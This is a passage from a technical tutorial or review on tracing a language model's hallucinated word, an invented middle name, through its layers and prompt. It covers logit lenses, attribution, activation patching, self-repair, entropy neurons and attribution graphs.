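1. Feed the model the exact token ids up to "Elena", and save the vector at that position after every layer. If the commitment step came earlier, at "full" in "Her full name was", do the same at "Her" and compare "full" with its alternatives.
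2. Apply the logit lens to each vector. Check that the reading after the last layer matches the probabilities from the replay.
3. Plot the probabilities of "Rose" and "Marsh" and the insertion probability by layer. For the insertion probability, add up the same list of middle-name tokens at every layer.
4. Plot the logit difference, which is the logit of "Rose" minus the logit of "Marsh". In the middle layers both probabilities may be tiny. If they are 0.0004 and 0.0002, neither is visible on the plot, but "Rose" is already twice as likely, a logit difference of 0.69.
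5. Repeat this with matched names. These are other invented chemists, in the same sentence and with the same number of tokens, for whom the model writes no middle name.

The investigator picked the matched names by their outcome, so their curves must differ from Elena Marsh's at the last layer. The useful evidence is the layer where the curves separate. If the insertion probability rises at layer 20 for every name and falls back later only for the matched ones, the early rise reflects the form of a biography, and the later layers produce the difference between the names.

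Another useful measure is the probability of "Rose" divided by the insertion probability at each layer. The insertion probability might rise at layer 20 while this share stays flat until layer 29. The network would then be giving more probability to a middle name well before it shifted that probability towards "Rose" in particular.

Suppose the final model gives "Rose" 0.90 and "Marsh" 0.10, as in the comparison of checkpoints, so that the logit difference ends at ln 9, or 2.2. It could get there in several ways (all values are illustrative):

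| Logit difference, "Rose" minus "Marsh" | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 26 | Layer 29 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preference | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Late preference | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Reversed preference | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 2.2 |

A preference for the name in early layers suggests that it was available well before the output. It may have come from a retrieved page that mentions some other Rose, or from a strong association in the weights. Running the model again without the page would distinguish between these explanations.

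When the preference forms late, the lens shows no preference for "Rose" until the last few layers. We would expect this pattern if the model were guessing from general name frequencies, perhaps sharpened by post-training. The same plot for the base model would show whether the late rise existed before post-training. True answers also tend to settle late, so a late rise is not a sign that the answer is false.

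In the reversed case, "Marsh" leads until about layer 29 and then falls behind. It may lead early only because it appears in the user's request. The matched names are a way to test this, because their surnames are in the request too. If those surnames keep their lead to the end, the layers after 26 are the place to look for whatever raised "Rose" or lowered "Marsh".

The investigator should also read the last position of the prompt, before the answer begins. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) did this in *MicroLens* with Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer open-weight model from Google, prompted to reason step by step. For single-fact questions that the model answered correctly, the J-lens ranked the answer first somewhere in the prompt in 92% of cases, before the model had written any reasoning. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5%. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer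 ranked first in only 5%. If "Rose" is readable before the answer starts, the name may not have come from the choice of "full", although that choice may still have determined whether the model wrote it.

### Failing to retrieve a fact and failing to select it

Researchers have used lenses to check whether the right answer was present inside a model that gave a wrong one. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues tested three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters (Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J) on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank facts. They started from a two-step account of recall, in which MLPs in the lower layers retrieve attributes of the subject and attention heads in the upper layers then select the one that answers the question.

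To tell the two failures apart, they applied the logit lens to the output of each MLP at the subject's last token. They counted an error as a failure to select if the right answer was in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and as a failure to retrieve otherwise. Failures to select made up 78% of Llama-2's errors and 70% of Pythia's, but only 33% of GPT-J's.

That test is lenient. For Llama-2, the top 1% means the first 320 tokens, and the model has 32 layers. If the ranks were random and independent, the right answer would reach the top 1% in at least one layer in 1 − 0.99³², or 27%, of cases. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, and a common answer, such as a large country's name, may rank highly for many subjects, so some of the "retrieved" facts may be general associations. For Elena Marsh, the distinction applies only if someone knows her real middle name, and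 the ranks need to be compared with those for other chemists' names, as the probabilities were.

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) looked for better evidence that a model knows a fact. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on the same facts in different wordings and kept the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear.

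For each type of fact, the researchers found the layer before the output at which the right token most often ranked first. At that layer, the right token ranked first, on average, in 78% of cases where the model answered correctly and 31% of cases where it answered wrongly. In most failures, then, the right token never reached the top. In some, it rose in the middle layers and then fell again, as in the reversed pattern.

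The term "hallucination" is broad here, since only about half of the roughly 200 errors sorted by hand were wrong entities. The others were irrelevant text or expressions of uncertainty, like the reply about Barrow.

With the logit lens, the wrong token became readable only in the last two layers, but with the tuned lens it was readable before layer 20, and in some cases from the first layer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model skips retrieving the fact and starts guessing at an early stage. Some of this apparent early guessing may come from the tuned lens itself, because it is trained to predict the model's final output from whatever information a layer contains.

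### When false answers settle

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens on up to 500 confident errors and 500 equally confident correct answers from each model. For each answer, they found the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the final token stayed in first place.

In the tuned 32-layer Mistral model, false answers settled at layer 28.4 on average and true ones at 27.3. In the tuned 36-layer Qwen model, both settled at about layer 35.3 on average. Every group in the base and tuned models settled, on average, in the last 15% of the layers. Post-training changed the timing little in Mistral, but in Qwen it moved the average settling point for false answers from 89% to 98% of the network's depth.

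They also tracked the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. In Mistral, it stayed below about 0.3 up to layer 26 and then passed 4 within three layers. A margin of 4 means that the top token is about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as the second. The curve was nearly the same for true answers, false answers and confident answers from the base model.

The choice of cases explains some of the similarity. A token with a probability of 0.95 must lead every rival by at least ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, so any group of confident answers will end with a large margin. The choice of cases may also explain why Jiang and colleagues could detect errors from the shape of tuned-lens or logit-lens curves, with a reported success rate of 88%, while Huang and colleagues found the settling layer to be a poor detector. Its AUROC was 0.61 for Mistral and 0.50 (chance level) for Qwen. Jiang and colleagues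 did not match their right and wrong answers on confidence, so their classifier may partly have learned to recognise low-confidence answers.

The paper's main text reports high entropy in the middle layers for all groups, above 2 nats, while the appendix reports that entropy there had collapsed in the tuned models compared with the base models. Both can be true, because entropy over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can be as high as 10.4 nats, so it could fall a long way and still be above 2. The finding that answers settle late doesn't depend on which description is right.

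*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes hallucination as a staged process in which the model's internal state moves away from the facts and, at a "commitment layer", can no longer return. This is compatible with a false answer that appears only at the end, because the settling layer marks only when the false token takes first place for good. The state may lean towards that token, or away from the true one, many layers earlier.

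Huang and colleagues' own data suggest that something does differ earlier, although they write that confident errors give no early warning. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to separate confident errors from confident correct answers using the vectors at a single layer, and the AUROC was already about 0.74 at layer 8 of 32. This doesn't confirm the staged account, because the probes may have detected that a question concerned an obscure subject, before any false answer had formed. The two accounts therefore don't contradict each other, but a prediction that settles at a late layer doesn't show that the error began late. To find the layer after which an error can't be undone, researchers would have to change the model's state at different layers and see whether the answer recovers.

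### Where a lens is blind

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. They showed recognisable concepts from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and the next token after that. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read what they hold. An investigator who doesn't find "Rose" at layer 6 has therefore learned very little. Even in the middle layers, the directions the J-lens reads account for at most 10% of the variation in the vectors.

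The averaging in the J-lens is another limitation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows why averaging over later positions gives sensible words. It also found that a small number of position pairs accounted for most of the Jacobians' total size, so the average may reflect a few strong links in the text more than a general tendency.

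The J-lens seems to be worst at reading words with several meanings. In Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues found that it ranked a country's name first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked ordinary words from antonym and translation exercises only about 200th at their own tokens, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. "Rose" is a flower, a colour and a verb as well as a name, so a J-lens might miss it at a layer where it could read "Marie". Comparing the two names' curves could therefore be misleading.

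All three lenses score single tokens, so when a name such as "Rosalind" is split into several tokens, the investigator has to add "Ros" to the text and take a second reading. The lower ranks are often hard to interpret. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied, 39% of the tokens ranked second to fifth in Qwen's output were single characters. These may begin real names, but the ranking alone can't show which.

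### Subtracting one layer from another

If the later layers add the facts, subtracting an earlier layer's scores from the final ones might favour true words. DoLa, a decoding method from 2024, is based on this idea. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, the new logits are

z_final − α × z_earlier,

where α sets the strength of the subtraction. They counted how many confident errors disappeared and how many confident correct answers survived. Plain greedy decoding should have reproduced every error, but some disappeared there too, so the difference between the first two columns is what counts.

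| Model | Errors removed with DoLa | Errors removed with plain greedy decoding | Correct answers kept with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 0.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 3.2% | 99.0% |
| Tülu 3 (DPO version) | 2.2% | 0.5% | 98.3% |

A setting that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another. DoLa had almost no effect on Llama-3.1, but with it Qwen lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers. The choice between normalised and raw scores also made a large difference. In a separate test on Qwen, the researchers subtracted layer 35 with α = 0.2, and all the correct answers survived with normalised scores but only 1% with raw scores. With raw scores, the median rank of the right token on the errors also fell from 7 to 4,533.

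These results apply to Huang and colleagues' version, which subtracts a fixed layer at a fixed strength. But the layers where answers settle suggest a more general problem. If true and false answers both emerge in the last few layers, subtracting an earlier layer favours both. And if the earlier layer gives all the candidate names similar scores, the subtraction lowers them equally and leaves their order unchanged. Whether DoLa improves an answer is therefore only weak evidence of whether the model had the right fact.

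### Readable words that the model does not use

Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". At the token "Dallas", the J-lens typically had the state among its top five words from layer 7, but the logit lens only from layer 22. "Texas" was also readable at the last token of the prompt, a few layers before "Austin". Even a clear reading like this doesn't establish that the word affected the output.

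The researchers then replaced the part of the vector that the lens reads as "Texas" with the corresponding part for "California". When they did this at "Dallas" in layer 21, the model gave the new state's capital for 92% of 40 such pairs of states. At the last token, the same swap worked for at most 8% of the pairs, although the lens showed "Texas" just as clearly there. The model had used the copy of the state at "Dallas" to find the capital, and the copy at the last token seems to have had little effect.

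"Rose" could likewise be readable at "Elena" from layer 20 without contributing to the choice, which could instead depend mostly on the vector at "chemist" or "Marsh" in the user's request. A lens can show at which layer the name becomes readable, but finding out what produced it requires an intervention, which means changing part of the prompt or the computation and measuring the effect on the probability of "Rose".

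## Tracing the word to parts of the prompt and of the network

The prompt is the easiest place to intervene. The investigator changes one part of it, replays the answer up to the commitment step and measures how much the logit difference between "Rose" and "Marsh" shifts. The investigator can do this without the model's weights if a service can continue a partly written answer and returns log-probabilities, because the log-probability of "Rose" minus that of "Marsh" equals the difference between their logits.

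### Editing the prompt

Suppose the prompt also contains a retrieved page about a chemistry prize, which mentions a winner named Rose Keller. The results for the tuned model might look like this (all values are illustrative):

| Change to the prompt | Logit difference, "Rose" minus "Marsh" | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | |
| "Elena" becomes "Greta" | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| "chemist" becomes "teacher" | 2.1 | −0.1 |
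| "biography" becomes "description" | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| Retrieved page deleted | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The first name has the largest effect here, followed by the request for a biography. The page has little effect, so the name probably didn't come from the other Rose. The effects don't add up to a fixed total because parts of a prompt interact. For example, asking for a biography may make a middle name more likely after "Elena" but not after "Greta".

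Replacing a word is usually safer than deleting it. Deleting the name leaves a request that no longer identifies anyone, and the model may react to the odd wording. But each replacement has its own associations, so trying ten first names is better than trying one. "Elena" also has to change in both the request and the answer, or the model can still get the name from the remaining copy.

Deleting one part of the prompt at a time can miss the effect of duplicated information. Suppose two retrieved pages mention Rose Keller. Deleting either page alone leaves the logit difference at 2.2, so both look irrelevant, but deleting both lowers it to −1.8.

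*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random combinations instead. It splits the supplied documents into parts, usually sentences, and leaves out each part with a 50% chance. It records the probability p of the original statement for each combination, then fits a linear formula to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with one weight per part. The fit sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the two-page example, an ordinary linear fit to the four possible combinations would give each page a weight of 2.0. This correctly identifies both pages but wrongly predicts that deleting just one would lower the log-odds by 2.0.

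In one example, ContextCite tested 32 combinations of sentences from a 98-sentence text, while deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the supplied text, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

Text with a high weight made the statement more likely, but it doesn't necessarily support the statement. The Rose Keller page could get a high weight even though it contains nothing about Elena Marsh. If no sentence gets much weight, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model drew on knowledge from pretraining. But the method never changes the user's question, so the question's wording could also have led to the statement.

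### Attention and gradients as shortcuts

Every forward pass computes attention weights, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. They measure how much a head reads from each position, but not how this affects the output. For example, a head may attend strongly to "Marsh" in the request and copy the surname, which makes "Rose" less likely. In the ContextCite tests, attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but much worse on Phi-3-mini.

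Gradients measure how the statement's log-probability responds to a tiny change in a word's input vector. Deleting the word is a much larger change and can have a different effect. The version in the ContextCite tests also used only the gradient's size, so it could not show whether a word made the statement more or less likely.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how far to rely on each head. The score of a part s of the prompt is

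score(s) = Σ θ(h) × A(h, s), with the sum over all heads h in all layers,

where A(h, s) is the attention that head h pays to s while the model writes the statement. The researchers fit the coefficients θ(h) to deletion experiments on other examples, so a new answer needs no deletions of its own. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the distances of a kicker's field goals. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the source text, while two others attended to words that seemed unrelated.

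The method was about as accurate as methods that need many deletions for each answer, and several times faster. It also works on a model's intermediate reasoning, so it could identify the sentence that led to "Rose" in the final answer. The investigator can then check this by deleting the sentence.

### When the prompt contains the right fact

A model can also fail to use a fact in the prompt. For example, it might write "Rose" even though a retrieved page gives the chemist's name as Elena Jane Marsh. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors by giving Llama-2-7B-chat 5,000 questions about films. Each question came with a list of short facts, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", that included the ones needed for the answer.

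They calculated two scores for each answer. Concentration compares the attention paid to the facts that link the question to the right answer with the attention paid to the rest of the supplied text. Alignment is the similarity between the model's vectors for the answer tokens, taken near the last layer, and the closest of the relevant facts. Splitting the answers at the median of each score gave these error rates:

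| | Low concentration | High concentration |
|---|---|---|
| High alignment | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Low alignment | 22.2% | 10.9% |

On questions that required two linked facts, the group with high concentration and low alignment had the highest error rate, 54.4%. Low alignment was therefore the more consistent warning sign. Li and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers fail to take in the supplied facts and that the model relies instead on what it learned in training.

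The evidence for this mechanism is weak. The study is observational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the absolute correlations with whether an answer was right were only 0.15 for alignment and 0.05 for concentration. The vectors near the last layer include everything that attention and the MLPs have added, so they can't show that the MLPs caused the error. A low similarity to the supplied facts also doesn't show that the wrong answer came from memory.

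The paper treats attention to the linking facts as a shortcut, but in a one-step question the linking fact itself gives the answer. A classifier trained on the two scores detected errors with an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-2 and 0.85 for a Qwen model. However, the researchers used the right answer to find the linking facts, and someone checking whether an answer is right wouldn't have it.

An investigator can test a single case more directly by editing the supplied fact. If replacing "Jane" with "Clara" on the page doesn't change either name's probability, the model isn't using that fact at this position. If "Clara" becomes more probable but is still less probable than "Rose", the model has used the page, but something else outweighed it.

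### Adding up contributions inside the network

To find out what outweighed it, the investigator needs the weights. Direct logit attribution uses the sum described earlier, in which the starting vector, every attention head and every MLP each add a term to a token's logit. The logit difference is then approximately

z(Rose) − z(Marsh) = Σ (W(Rose) − W(Marsh)) · o(c) / s, with the sum over all components c,

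where o(c) is the vector that component c added at the position of "Elena", and W(Rose) and W(Marsh) are the two tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix. The term s is the scale of the final normalisation, held at the value it had in the original run. Suppose the contributions fall into these groups (again illustrative):

| Components | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Heads that copy names from the request | −1.8 |
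| MLPs that respond to the format of a biography | +2.6 |
| MLPs that associate first names with middle names | +0.9 |
| Everything else | +0.5 |
| Total | +2.2 |

The copying heads lower the difference by raising the logit of "Marsh", which is in the request, but here the MLPs outweigh them. The sum gives only numbers, so the investigator has to justify labels such as "biography format" by checking how each component behaves on other texts.

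The format MLPs' +2.6 could come from a preference for middle names in general or for "Rose" in particular. To tell these apart, the investigator can compute the same MLPs' contribution to the difference between the average logit of other common middle names and the logit of "Marsh". If that is +2.5, only 0.1 of the +2.6 raises "Rose" above the average of the other names.

The approximation can be close. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions to the gap between two tokens added up to within 0.04 of the exact value, 4.31. But a small total can hide large opposing effects. In the same example, the parts of the last layer's output related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5, but other parts of the layer cancelled most of that, leaving a total of +0.7.

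An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so its contribution can also be divided among those positions, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does. Of the −1.8 from the copying heads, perhaps −1.7 comes from "Marsh" in the request. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these shares over whole spans of the prompt.

This goes back only one step, because the vector at "Marsh" already contains information from earlier words. *DePass* (2025) keeps the stream divided into one part per prompt token through all the layers, and the parts add up to the final logit. Any such division needs a rule for splitting the output of the network's nonlinear steps, so each token's share depends partly on that rule.

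### Activation patching

Direct logit attribution breaks down a run that has already happened. Activation patching changes the run by replacing an activation with one from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". For the middle name, it works as follows:

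1. Run the model on the "Elena Marsh" prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is 2.2.
2. Run it on a matched prompt, such as the one with "Greta Marsh". The logit difference is −0.8.
3. Run the "Greta" prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the "Elena" run.
4. Calculate how much of the gap this closes:

   patching score = (patched − Greta) / (Elena − Greta),

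   where each term is a logit difference. If the patched run gives 0.7, the score is (0.7 + 0.8)/(2.2 + 0.8), or 50%.
5. Repeat this for the residual stream at every layer and position. Then patch the attention and MLP outputs where the score changes, and finally individual heads.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. They should share a surname, because "Marsh" has to remain the alternative to "Rose". The replacement must be a first name that the model follows directly with the surname. It has to appear in both the request and the answer, so patching only one of those positions may restore only part of the effect.

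The pair of prompts also determines which components can score highly. Both prompts here ask for a biography, so the format MLPs may do the same thing in both runs and score close to zero, however much they contribute. To study them, the investigator needs a second pair in which both prompts keep "Elena" but one replaces "biography" with "description".

Some studies add random noise to the input vectors of the name instead of using a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual questions in GPT-2 XL and found that noise produced peaks two to five times as high in the MLP layers. They suspect that noise gives the network inputs unlike any from real text and so disrupts its normal mechanisms. They recommend replacing words rather than adding noise.

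Patching works in both directions, and it is worth testing both because the results can differ. Zhang and Nanda restore saved activations in the altered run, while García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, put activations from other prompts into the original run and look for a drop. If either of two components is enough to produce "Rose", restoring one brings the name back, but disrupting one changes little. If both are necessary, disrupting one removes the name, but restoring one doesn't bring it back.

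Restoring the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the position that predicts the word, always gives a score of 100%, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow. That score therefore doesn't help locate where in the network the word came from. The layers and positions where the score first rises are more informative.

### Why logit difference is usually the better measure

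A change in the logits barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. If "Rose" and "Marsh" are the only candidates, raising the logit difference from −6 to −5 raises the probability of "Rose" only from 0.25% to 0.67%. Probability is an especially poor measure for finding components that work against the word. If the word's probability in the altered run is already 0.25%, no component can lower it by more than 0.25 percentage points.

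Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 Small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads that make the right name less likely. Using matched prompts, Zhang and Nanda found both heads when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. With either measure, they found only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output, so patching heads one at a time can miss important ones.

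Logit difference can also miss a change in the model's top choice. A patch that makes "Jane" the most likely token could lower the logits of "Rose" and "Marsh" equally, leaving their difference unchanged. García-Carrasco and colleagues compare the correct token with whichever alternative has the highest logit, which would detect this. The investigator can also record the insertion probability and the full ranking for each patch.

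### Why the two methods can disagree

A component might have a high patching score even if it contributes almost nothing directly to the logit difference. *Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. Patching normally measures the total of both effects, while direct logit attribution estimates only the direct effect.

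An MLP in layer 12 might write information about the origin of the first name, which a later MLP turns into a preference for "Rose". *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) identifies this as the most serious gap in direct scores for early heads, because no linear reading of the stream can detect it. Later heads can also amplify or cancel a contribution. In the illustrative case, replacing "Elena" lowered the logit difference by 3.0, but the name-association MLPs contributed only 0.9 directly. Some of the rest may have passed through the "biography format" MLPs, in which case their label is incomplete.

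The opposite disagreement occurs when later components compensate for a change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers disabled attention layers while a model recalled facts, and later layers changed their output to make up for part of the loss. For the attention layer at layer 23, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the altered network.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation for a single head as

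self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If disabling a head removes 0.9 of direct effect but the logit falls by only 0.3, the self-repair is −0.3 − (−0.9) = 0.6. On ordinary text, the paper found that self-repair of individual heads was incomplete and noisy. Because self-repair can hide a component's contribution, a small patching effect is weak evidence that the component contributed little in the original run.

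### Neurons that change confidence

Direct logit attribution can also miss a component because it holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons in the last MLP, which work through that scale. They add a large vector in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. This barely changes any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream larger, so the normalisation shrinks all the logits. The ranking stays nearly the same while the distribution spreads out, much as it does at a higher temperature.

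Suppose such a neuron increases the scale by 25%. The logit difference falls from 2.2 to 2.2/1.25 = 1.76. If "Rose" and "Marsh" share all the probability, "Rose" falls from 90% to 85%. Direct logit attribution would still give the neuron a contribution close to zero.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama-2 7B. They gave GPT-2 Small sequences in which the second half repeated the first. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been keeping the model from becoming too confident. A change in such neurons during post-training could make a model more certain of "Rose" but, like a change of temperature, it couldn't explain why "Rose" became more likely than "Marsh".

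The same study describes neurons that move the output towards or away from the general frequency of each token in the training text. In Pythia 410M, one of these neurons brought the output closer to the general frequencies by making common tokens less likely, because the model was already predicting them too often. Such a neuron might therefore not favour a common name such as "Rose", even when the model has nothing better to go on. An investigator who suspects one has to measure whether it made "Rose" more or less likely.

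### A failure that researchers could correct but not explain

These methods are easiest to use on short prompts that differ in one word. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied them to a web agent, a model that carries out tasks on websites one action at a time. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempt tasks on live websites, taking up to ten steps per task. The prompt at each step listed the available actions, and they counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. Of the 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, for example, the model tried to type into a search field that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Many of the invented elements had plausible names such as "Search" or "Find".

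The failure was partly predictable before the model wrote anything. A probe on the last token of the prompt separated upcoming hallucinated actions from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers also steered the model towards valid actions by adding probe directions to its activations. The best setting corrected 85% of the hallucinated actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into hallucinations. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, the hallucinated share would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%.

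The 85% came from steering at the start of the text that identifies the page element, after the model had written a short thought. The probe's score of 0.80 came from earlier, at the end of the prompt, where the best steering setting corrected 41.5% and broke 10.8%. The reported percentages fit a test set with only 41 hallucinated actions, of which steering corrected 35. That would give a 95% interval of 72% to 93%. An action counted as corrected if it appeared on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

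Attempts to find the responsible components were much less successful. The best of several dozen combinations of adjustments, tripling the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halving that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24, corrected 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Adjusting the ten heads with the largest individual effects, along with three MLPs, corrected only about 4.5%. Amplifying a single MLP tenfold produced invalid actions, but these included meaningless strings of characters, unlike the model's usual plausible inventions.

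Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the web agent's errors were spread over many components. Narrower tasks can give a clearer result. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to 50 transformers that sort elliptic curves into two classes. One MLP layer contributed, on average, 7.5 times as much as individual attention heads.

They also looked for the part of the prompt that led the model to write "Search". Adding noise to the list of actions lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 when they added noise to the task description. The list therefore mattered, but the test could not show which of its properties led to the invented element. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.36, while restoring any single attention or MLP output raised it by at most 0.075. The larger increase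 doesn't locate the cause, because layer 27 is the model's last and the stream there seems to have determined the output by itself. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history when the list was corrupted.

A matched pair was hard to build. When the researchers removed the valid action that the model had chosen and ran the model again, it hallucinated in only 38% of cases. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time and were often on different pages. Comparing their activations after that would mix the effect of the missing action with the effects of every other difference between the pages.

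The steering direction also worked less well when the researchers changed the action list in the prompt from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list. It corrected 58% of hallucinated actions instead of 85%, and the probes did worse too. The 58% seems to come from only 31 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that the direction partly encoded how the list was written. Features from an existing interpretability tool did not help, because most of them promoted words unrelated to the errors.

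So the researchers could often predict and correct the failure without knowing what caused it. A probe can predict an error from any signal that tends to accompany it, and steering can correct the error if the intervention is strong enough to outweigh the cause. In the biography case, a direction that suppresses all middle names would remove "Rose" whether the name came from the request, an association with "Elena" or post-training. It would probably also remove the documented middle names of other chemists.

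## Tracing the word through the model's internal features

Labels for groups of MLPs, such as "biography format", are coarse because a whole MLP does many unrelated things. Most single neurons do too, so researchers split a model's activations into smaller units that are easier to interpret. These units, called features, are directions that each respond to a recognisable concept, such as first names or unfamiliar people. An attribution graph then maps how the active features influenced one another and one output token.

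### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds another model's activations from a few features at a time. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues use SAEs of this form:

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a · W_dec + b_dec

The vector x comes from the residual stream, and a is a much longer list of numbers, one per feature. JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each row of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active features, so a larger λ favours fewer active features.

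Suppose an SAE rebuilds the vector at "Elena" as 6 times "female first name", 4 times "opening of a biography" and 2 times "chemistry", leaving a remainder it can't reproduce. People label each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, so the labels can be too broad or wrong.

An SAE describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output through sparse features, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer m is

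y(m) = Σ W(k→m) · a(k), with the sum over all layers k up to m,

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k. The researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

### Building an attribution graph

For the middle name, the procedure is:

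1. Run the model on the exact text up to "Elena", with transcoder features in place of the MLPs. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. This replacement model gives exactly the original output, but only for this text.
2. Calculate the influence of each active feature on every later one. With attention and scales fixed, this is the feature's activation times a fixed weight. If "opening of a biography" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.3 towards a feature that promotes middle names, it contributes 1.2. The contributions to a feature add up to its input before the threshold.
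3. Choose the output to explain. This is usually one token's logit, but the logit difference between "Rose" and "Marsh" is closer to the investigator's question.
4. Prune the features and connections that had little influence on that output.
5. Group features that play the same role, such as three features for different uses of "biography", and label the groups.
6. Test the graph in the original model by inhibiting or boosting a group and measuring the effect on the output.

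Pruning has to count indirect influence. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every connection and rescale the connections into each feature to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose 0.2 of the input to the "Rose" logit comes directly from the biography feature and 0.4 from a middle-name feature, which in turn gets half its input from the biography feature. The biography feature's total influence is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the signs are gone, a feature that made "Rose" less likely can also rank highly, so the investigator has to check the original connections. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes but only about 20% of the explained behaviour.

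Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, free software for building these graphs, which can be explored on the website Neuronpedia. It supports Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. It can trace a chosen direction, such as a logit difference, as well as a single token. Transcoders exist for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, so an investigator can build graphs of the same word before and after instruction tuning, although the two sets of features may not match one to one.

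### Features for known and unknown names

Before asking where "Rose" came from, the investigator can check whether the model recognised Elena Marsh. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that separate known from unknown entities in Gemma 2, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then compared how often each SAE feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

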